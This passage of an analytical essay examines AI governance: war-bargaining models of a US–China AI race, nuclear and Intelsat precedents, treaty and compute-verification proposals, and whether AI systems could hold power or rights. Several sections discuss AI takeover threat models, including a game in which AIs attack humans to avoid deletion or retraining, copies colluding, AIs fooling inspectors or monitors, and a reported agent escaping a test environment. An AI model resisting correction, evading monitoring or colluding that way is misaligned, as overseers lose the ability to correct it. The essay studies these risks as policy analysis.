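If the damage from war were 55 for each side instead of 10, South would have no reason to attack even with the sudden jump. A nuclear war would damage the United States and China far more than that, which is probably the best reason to doubt that an AI race would lead to open war. That reason is weaker for less destructive attacks, such as disabling a rival's data centers. South would also do better to wait if it put the chance of the jump below about 44% and North offered as much as it credibly could. Ege Erdil's and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts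 of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 fall on either side of 44%, although an explosion would not necessarily favor one country.

Powell argues that the same mechanism also explains wars in which one side could gain a lot by striking first, or in which a concession would make the other side stronger in the next negotiation. AI could create both situations. A surprise cyberattack might cripple a rival's research, and a government that sold advanced chips to settle one dispute would face a stronger opponent in the next. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of preemptive war before any state has it.

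Better information can make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. An inspector who confirmed that a rival was about to pull far ahead might have the same effect. But work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, introduced in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, supports inspection. They argue that most large, sudden shifts in power come from a deliberate military program, which rivals can deter by threatening war if they detect it early. If they can't detect such programs, they may attack a country that doesn't have one, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Inspections therefore need to begin while a state can still be dissuaded from building the AI system.

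### The bomb that nobody shared

The United States faced a version of this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal to design a system of international control. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, came up with many of the group's ideas.

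The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous atomic plant. It rejected letting countries run their own plants under inspection, because the same plants could make fuel or bombs and inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. Under the proposal, inspectors would have a much easier job, because any national uranium mine would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not be far ahead of the others.

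President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to block that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and destroying all existing bombs within three months, and he refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

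Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The Americans could have kept their bombs after the Soviets admitted inspectors and stopped their own program, or the Soviets could have kept inspectors out after the Americans destroyed their bombs. The veto mattered because Moscow expected to lose most votes in the Security Council. Even a different sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin was already building a bomb and may never have intended to stop.

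### The satellites that everybody shared

Intelsat, an international organization that built the first global communications satellite network, had a much easier start. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement to own the network together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how they divided control.

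Votes depended on how much each country used international telephone lines, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some European countries had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

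The Americans got these favorable terms by promising to renegotiate, and they kept the promise. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took day-to-day management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. Intelsat had already covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Here a dominant state gave up control on schedule, something North could not credibly promise South. But everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would give the Europeans more bargaining power by the time the new terms were due. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead in AI is growing. The stakes were also far lower, because nobody could have used a telephone network to disarm the Soviet Union. A country that Intelsat treated badly could lay more undersea cables, and armies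 had their own satellites.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought has drafted a treaty on this model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The treaty would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban training runs above a set size elsewhere unless the project approved them. China could join later as an ordinary member, and the proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier.

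The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules, including those outside the project, would share 10%, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model or changing the principles it follows would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

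The votes would be fixed because Forethought worries that a country could otherwise take over the project by outgrowing the rest. AI may let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Weighting the votes is meant to keep the United States interested. *Lit review of some international organisations* cites the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, as a warning. The Authority lacked weighted votes and failed to get the United States to join.

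The two-thirds rule may be weaker than it looks. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes (52 out of 77), enough to meet the two-thirds rule alone. It would still need the support of five of the other eight founders, so that requirement would be the main check on its power.

Besides votes, Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the data centers down. Each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. These measures could make it harder for the United States to take the AI and ignore the treaty. But the model has to be unlocked before anyone can use it, and the American government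 would control the buildings where half of the chips were running. That government might copy the unlocked model or disconnect the switches before the other countries could react.

The temporary arrangement would end five years after the project developed AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. That could be much too late to renegotiate. If the United States were far ahead of everyone else after five years, it would be in North's position in year two.

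Countries outside the project would have the same worry. Those that stopped their own advanced training would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The profits and access might be enough to keep a small country from objecting. A nuclear power such as China would want a promise it could enforce, and it couldn't rely on enforcing this one because the project might soon be able to disarm it. Forethought describes the design as a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

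Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also describes a convention that would start when AI reached certain levels of capability. The United States would then pause its most advanced work for a month while countries negotiated treaties. Governments might be paying attention by then, but a month may be too short, since Intelsat's founders took about two years to agree on a telephone network.

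### Peace by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argued that if a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first by spying and hacking and eventually perhaps by bombing its data centers, and that expecting this would deter any state from trying. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

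In the example, South would no longer need to trust North, because it could use sabotage to stop North from getting ahead. But if the jump were otherwise certain, South would stay at peace only if it thought sabotage had at least a 56% chance of preventing it.

That may be too optimistic. A company can keep backup copies of a model and restart its training elsewhere, so an attack might set it back a few weeks. If much of the progress comes from better methods, satellites may have nothing to detect. The forecaster Peter Wildeford has objected that a bid for AI dominance has no clear starting point. A missile strike is obvious, but a rival would have to decide which of many ordinary-looking training runs was the dangerous one.

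Bombing a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia could also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent, so the other side might not believe the threat. And a state that expected its rival to move data centers underground would have a reason to attack before the work was finished. Defenders of the idea can reply that states will be able to sabotage each other whether or not anyone makes it a strategy, so it is better to agree on what would provoke an attack. This seems right, but it means that states still need an agreement, and the risk of sabotage is a reason to negotiate one.

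### Counting chips

An agreement that limited computing power would need a way to catch cheating. Most proposals start with chips, because large training runs need huge numbers of them and only a few factories make the best ones. Yonadav Shavit described one system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the owner would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check the record. Governments would also track who bought the chips.

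The lower a treaty sets its limit on AI training, the harder violations are to detect. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a run of that size would need about 290,000 chips for 100 days. The building that held them would use as much electricity as a city, and a government would struggle to hide it. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, proposed a ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations. About 290 chips could do that in 100 days, and they would fit in an ordinary office building. The institute's draft would therefore require anyone with more than 16 such chips to keep them where inspectors could monitor them.

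Better methods would make any fixed limit less useful. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold each year, a model that took 290,000 chips today would take 29,000 next year and 290 in three years. The parties to a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Forethought would let its project change the threshold, but rivals might disagree about every change.

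The United States and China would also disagree about where to start. An equal limit on every training run would help China catch up, since the United States has far more chips, while a freeze on each country's total computing power would preserve the American lead. As in 1946, each side would want the other to give up its advantage first.

Inspection inside companies is further along. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators in the company, with about as much access as its own risk teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much AI research is done by AI and how the company allocates its computing power. But Anthropic is inviting evaluators it presumably finds acceptable, and it is much harder to imagine the Pentagon giving that access to Chinese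 officials, or Beijing giving it to Americans.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun talking about AI but have not agreed on any limits. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

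Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterward that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

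A communication channel for AI safety could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. This would address bad information, the first of Fearon's two causes of war, but not the danger that arises when both sides expect one of them to gain a lead.

The promise about military decisions is broader than the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But outsiders couldn't easily check the broader promise, because a drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and an army could change the software in minutes once a war began.

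### Limits that the companies propose

AI companies have been more specific than their governments. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

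Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman tied the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. They didn't propose a numerical limit, an inspector or a penalty. They said that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment in September, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. A company that pauses alone helps its rivals, so OpenAI has a reason to want a rule for everyone.

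Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work on shared measures but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a bad limit. His main examples appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards.

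Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though other ways of slowing down would be better.

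Kaplan also fears that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models bad aims. Anthropic says flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

These objections matter even more between states. If North and South agreed to a limit on loss, North could comply while using reinforcement learning to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 90%. South would be checking only the loss, so it would discover the increase too late.

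The American government could turn an agreement among American companies into law and punish cheating, which would solve the commitment problem among them. It couldn't do that to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. A limit that bound only American companies would slow the leaders and give Chinese companies a chance to pass them, so Washington would probably not keep it for long.

### Could AI make a deal easier?

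Inspection has usually failed partly because a government that lets foreign inspectors into a weapons laboratory also shows them its secrets. An AI inspector could examine the code and records inside a sealed facility, report only whether the site had broken the rules, and then be erased. AI could also compare satellite images, electricity use and chip sales across thousands of sites, which would otherwise take a great many analysts. Forethought suggests that AI might let members of a joint project check that nobody was using the project's models for military purposes.

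Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector. If Americans trained it, China would suspect that it had been taught to overlook American violations or smuggle out secrets. The two countries could build it together from code that both had examined, or each could bring its own and treat any disagreement between the two as a reason to investigate further. Neither method would help much if the AI under inspection could fool the inspectors.

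AI could also speed up negotiation by testing thousands of possible terms and finding trades that human diplomats would miss. But in the example, North and South fight even though they already know all the numbers and nothing impedes their talks. Easier bargaining helps only if it produces something that will make North keep its word in year two.

AI might do that more directly. North could train its military AI to honor the even split and refuse any order to break it. If South could check the training, and nobody could retrain the system without South's consent, North couldn't easily take back its promise. No ruler has ever been able to do this with a human army. But North would be giving South a veto over its defenses, and would probably want the same over South's.

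### A treaty or a new sovereign?

States can accept extensive inspection without giving up sovereignty. The European Union's members obey a common court but keep their own armies. AI agreements would differ in what they left their members able to do.

| Arrangement | What would the joint body decide? | Who would have the force? | Could a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power with inspection | Whether members had kept to the limit | The members | Yes, and it could restart its own program |
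| The atomic authority of 1946 | Who could mine uranium and run atomic plants | The members | Only by seizing the plants on its territory |
| Forethought's joint project | What the most capable AI may do | The members at first, then perhaps the project | Perhaps not once superintelligence existed |

A treaty that limited computing power would leave states sovereign, since each could still defend itself and withdraw. The atomic authority would have divided sovereignty by subject, with the final say over uranium but nothing else, and it would have had no army to seize more power. Baruch's ban on the veto went further, because a majority could have ordered that a great power be punished, but other great powers would still have had to carry out the order.

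Forethought's project starts as a treaty among states. If the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government, the treaty will have created a new sovereign, even if its text protects every member's independence. The members would then depend on the project's internal rules, such as the founders' votes and the divided keys to the model, as citizens depend on a constitution.

The right to leave keeps a treaty from turning into a government, but it also makes the treaty weaker. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other countries had more than three years to respond but failed to stop it. If AI research were going ten times faster than today, a state could make two and a half years of progress, at the present pace, during a three-month notice period.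 A longer notice period wouldn't help unless inspectors could keep the state's AI computers switched off until it ended.

States therefore have to choose how early to act. Holding North's chance of winning below 67.5% requires inspectors and a credible threat of punishment from states that are still nearly as strong. Once that chance reaches 90%, only a body stronger than North could make it keep its promises, and every other state would be subject to that body too.

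## Can AI systems be given a share of power?

If no state can make a dominant state keep its promises, an AI system might do it instead. Two rival countries could let an AI inspect their data centers and shut down any that broke their treaty. Whether the AI would then hold power in its own right depends on its role.

AI can take part in government as a tool, an official or a party. A tool serves whoever uses it, as when a ministry drafts a budget with AI. An official has assigned duties and some discretion, but whoever assigned the duties can lawfully take them back. An AI that inspects compliance with a treaty between two countries would be an official even if neither country could dismiss it alone, because they could dismiss it together. A party has claims of its own, such as a right to keep its computing power, and can assert them against everyone else.

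A country divides sovereignty with an AI only if the AI is a party to the division and has final authority over something, and nobody else can lawfully take that authority away. Most proposals for sharing power with AI would give it much less than that.

### A fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems are now actors as well as tools, joining people, the state and enterprises. They count an AI system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. A program that decides which job applicants get an interview could qualify. They don't claim that such a program is a person, and point out that the law treats companies as actors without supposing that they have minds.

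They sort power into five kinds:

- Economic power is control over money, jobs and other resources.
- Epistemic power is control over data and over what people accept as fact.
- Narrative power is influence over how people interpret those facts.
- Authoritative power comes from other people's belief that someone has a right to command.
- Physical power is the ability to use force or restrict movement.

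They think AI's influence is now greatest over facts and narratives, and that this influence can spread to the other kinds of power. For example, an army that uses AI to pick targets turns information into physical force.

The proposed checks follow Madison. Communities could refuse to have an AI system used locally, people could override its high-stakes decisions, and its authority would expire unless someone renewed it. Independent bodies could demand records. Some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims, might be off limits to AI. Governments would build their own AI so that they didn't depend entirely on companies.

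All these checks treat AI as an official, because people hold every one of them and authority that expires unless renewed is only delegated. AI also influences the other actors, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give examples such as outpacing regulators, spreading misinformation and manipulating prices. In these examples AI causes trouble for the other actors rather than exercising a lawful power like a president's veto.

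They also describe AI's legitimacy as borrowed. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government switched to teachers' assessments. It could do this because the algorithm had only the authority the government had lent it.

Calling AI an actor also risks hiding the people who control it. The company that owns a hiring program can change it or switch it off, but if the law treated the program as the decision-maker, the company might escape blame for rejecting people unfairly. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave the question of who should be held responsible for such harm to later work.

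### Giving AI something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes making AI a party, but only in private law. It considers AI systems that can plan, have aims people don't share, and might win a fight with humanity but can't be sure of it. Under current law, an AI's owner may delete or retrain it, so an AI that wants to keep its aims has a reason to resist. The police and army would side with the owner, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too, and people who expect this have a reason to act first.

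Their game treats humans as one player and AIs as the other. For humans, attacking includes switching the AIs off or retraining them.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000.

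Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect deletion. A right not to be deleted might work better, but only for some payoffs. Suppose it meant that AIs that obeyed their owners got 1,500 and the owners got 3,500. The AIs would prefer this to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and the owners would prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would fail, because humans couldn't give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000 for themselves. The AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that cost humans money every year.

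Salib and Goldstein think trade would work better. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts could enforce millions of small deals, whereas a contract not to attack would be useless because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

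Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace between people. In one randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious violence. But the groups in each case had similar abilities and could not copy themselves, so this evidence applies less well to AI.

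### How long would the peace last?

The model does not account for people often valuing later gains less. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just increase the number of deals needed. That is true only if later gains are discounted very slightly. If each side valued every deal at 99.9% of the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 (3 ÷ 0.001), and attacking would still be worth more. A one-in-a-thousand chance of trade ending after each deal would have the same effect. Larger deals would solve the problem, so the argument depends on how much trade is worth compared with what an attacker could seize.

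It also fails if both sides know when trade will end. In the final round, attacking would beat making one last deal. Each side would expect that attack and want to strike a round earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every round back to the first. An AI that expected to stop needing people on a known date would therefore be dangerous well before that date.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side has to trust the other to see it that way. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to a side, that side should trade only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 50%. The threshold rises to 83% if trade is worth 10,000, but is only 9% if trade is worth 5,100. Salib and Goldstein want to grant rights early, while AIs are still weak, partly to build this trust. Humans could exploit weak AIs at little risk, so choosing not to would show that humans meant to keep the peace.

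People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It may be better than people at repairing its own servers, but if computing power is scarce, it may prefer to pay people for the repairs and use all its chips to find primes. This works because people don't need AI chips to live. They do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better by taking theirs. Wages are also limited, because no AI would pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the job. If chips and robots became cheap enough, wages could be too low to live on.

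### Would property rights make AI stronger?

An AI could spend its earnings on weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used them to become so strong that it no longer feared people or gained from trading with them. They reply that such an AI would attack even without rights, so rights at worst delay the fight. But a delay could be disastrous if people might have won the earlier fight and would certainly lose the later one.

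Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to record how they used computing power and get human approval before improving themselves. An AI that owns property could be fined for breaking these rules, whereas one that expects to be deleted has nothing to lose. They oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, to improve themselves or to keep their activities private. They take no firm position on votes, but note that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts though they cannot vote.

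An AI with these rights would have no share of sovereignty, since a legislature could repeal them. But wealth can turn legal rights into effective control, as it did for the East India Company.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses going further by giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for and eventually many of the rights of adult humans, including the right to own themselves. It acknowledges that this appears risky. An AI that owned itself could refuse retraining, and people would lose their main way of correcting bad aims.

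### When overseers can't judge what they oversee

Checks on an AI official work only if somebody can tell when it has done wrong. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens may know less than officials, but they can follow an explanation, spot a bad result or find an expert who can.

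Rost drew six tests from political theory and AI safety research. He tried each on an existing institution, then applied all six to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited job, such as checking whether countries were keeping a treaty. People could override the authority, and its powers would need regular renewal. Rost also assumed that it was at least trying to do its job.

| Test | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligent authority |
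|---|---|---|
| Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Software that predicts reoffending for judges | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Does it have to explain itself and face penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Can people stop it from interfering arbitrarily? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
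| Does it act only where lower levels can't? | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Can the rest of the system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

The existing institutions had problems too, but a weakness in one check usually left the others working. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. Rost thinks several checks on a superintelligent authority would fail together because nobody would understand it well enough. Citizens couldn't assess its reasons, legislators couldn't judge its performance and courts couldn't tell whether it had abused its power. Another committee wouldn't help if its members couldn't understand the authority either.

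Limits on the authority's job might not last either. If it handled one problem much better than any government, legislatures might keep giving it more problems to handle. Each transfer could be lawful and popular, but together they would leave elected bodies with little to do.

Rost reached his results by argument, since no such authority exists to experiment on. He also took most of his tests from democratic theories that require citizens to understand and challenge those who govern them, so an authority that nobody can understand was always likely to do badly. Rost answers that the tests don't reject everything, since they gave mixed results for existing institutions.

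A stronger reply is that people can often judge results without understanding how someone achieved them, as patients do with surgeons. Rost accepts that this could work for some tasks, but warns that a very capable AI might influence the figures people use to judge it. That is a good reason to give AI officials only jobs whose results people can check independently. If an AI reports an illegal data center, people can visit the site to see whether it is right, but they could not so easily check whether an AI had chosen the best foreign policy for the next 30 years.

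This problem may arrive well before superintelligence. Recent models have already become harder to oversee.

### Copies that act together

Madison's checks rely on officials being separate people with their own ambitions, but copies of one AI system could fill many offices. If copies of one model advised the president, drafted laws for Congress and wrote opinions for the courts, the three branches would still be legally separate but might act as one. Salib and Goldstein accept that identical copies that can coordinate are best treated as a single decision-maker.

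Copying would also undermine voting. If every copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win an election by running the most copies. A conspiracy among copies might also be hard to notice, because none of them would need to recruit an outsider who could give it away. The copies would still need electricity, chips and repairs, which gives people some chance to see what they are doing.

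Copies may not stay identical, since they could learn different things in different jobs. AI systems from different makers, trained for different aims, would be a more reliable safeguard. One could inspect another's work faster than any person could, and a system planning to seize power would risk the others reporting or resisting it. Even if several systems overthrew humanity together, each would then have to live with partners that had shown they would break an agreement. Rost agrees that several AIs checking each other might change some of his results, but he doesn't analyze that case.

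However, AI systems from different developers may still behave alike. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research suggesting that separately trained language models may develop similar internal representations, though this doesn't show how similarly they act. AIs with different aims might also share an interest in escaping human control. Even a stable balance of power among AIs could leave people without a share.

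Experiments could help settle whether AI systems would report each other's violations. Researchers could plant violations in one AI's work and ask two others to find them. If each inspector missed 10% and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. If 8% got past both, the second inspector would add very little. Researchers could also compare inspectors from the same maker with inspectors from different makers, and offer inspectors rewards for keeping quiet. It would be most useful to learn whether AIs kept reporting each other as they became more capable, including when they didn't know they were being tested. Good results from weak models would be only limited evidence about much stronger ones.

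### Should AI have no authority at all?

Some people would keep AI as a tool and let only humans make binding decisions. One reason is that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone a right to rule them, a point Rost takes from the philosopher David Estlund. Another is that people can grant authority later if AI proves trustworthy, but may be unable to take it back if they grant it too soon.

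In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but required warnings about its limits and didn't let it determine sentences. Such restrictions are harder to maintain when officials are busy or trust the software too much, and an AI can then gain effective control without anyone giving it authority. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a British system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud, while the staff who dealt with claimants relied on its outputs.

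Keeping AI as a tool also leaves all its power with its owner, which is dangerous if the owner is a would-be dictator. Models that refuse to help with power grabs would reduce that danger, and they need no authority to do so because refusing doesn't involve giving orders.

While nobody can be sure that alignment works, each view recommends something different:

| View | What to do now | Main danger if the AI has bad aims |
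|---|---|---|
| AI should have no authority | Keep people able to make decisions without it | It resists because it expects deletion, or controls people through its advice |
| AI can be an official | Give it narrow, revocable jobs with results people can check | It hides its failures and gains more duties |
| AI can own property and make contracts | Grant limited rights early, with duties attached | It uses its wealth to become too strong to restrain |
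| AI can hold final authority | Wait for much better evidence of alignment | Nobody can lawfully remove it, and perhaps nobody can do so by force |

The hardest choice is whether to grant AIs property rights early or withhold them. Property won't be needed to keep AIs peaceful if alignment succeeds, and it won't restrain them if they become overwhelmingly powerful. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore matters most in the period when AIs have bad aims but still have something to fear from people and something to gain from them. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and a few months might be too short for the trade that is supposed to keep the peace.
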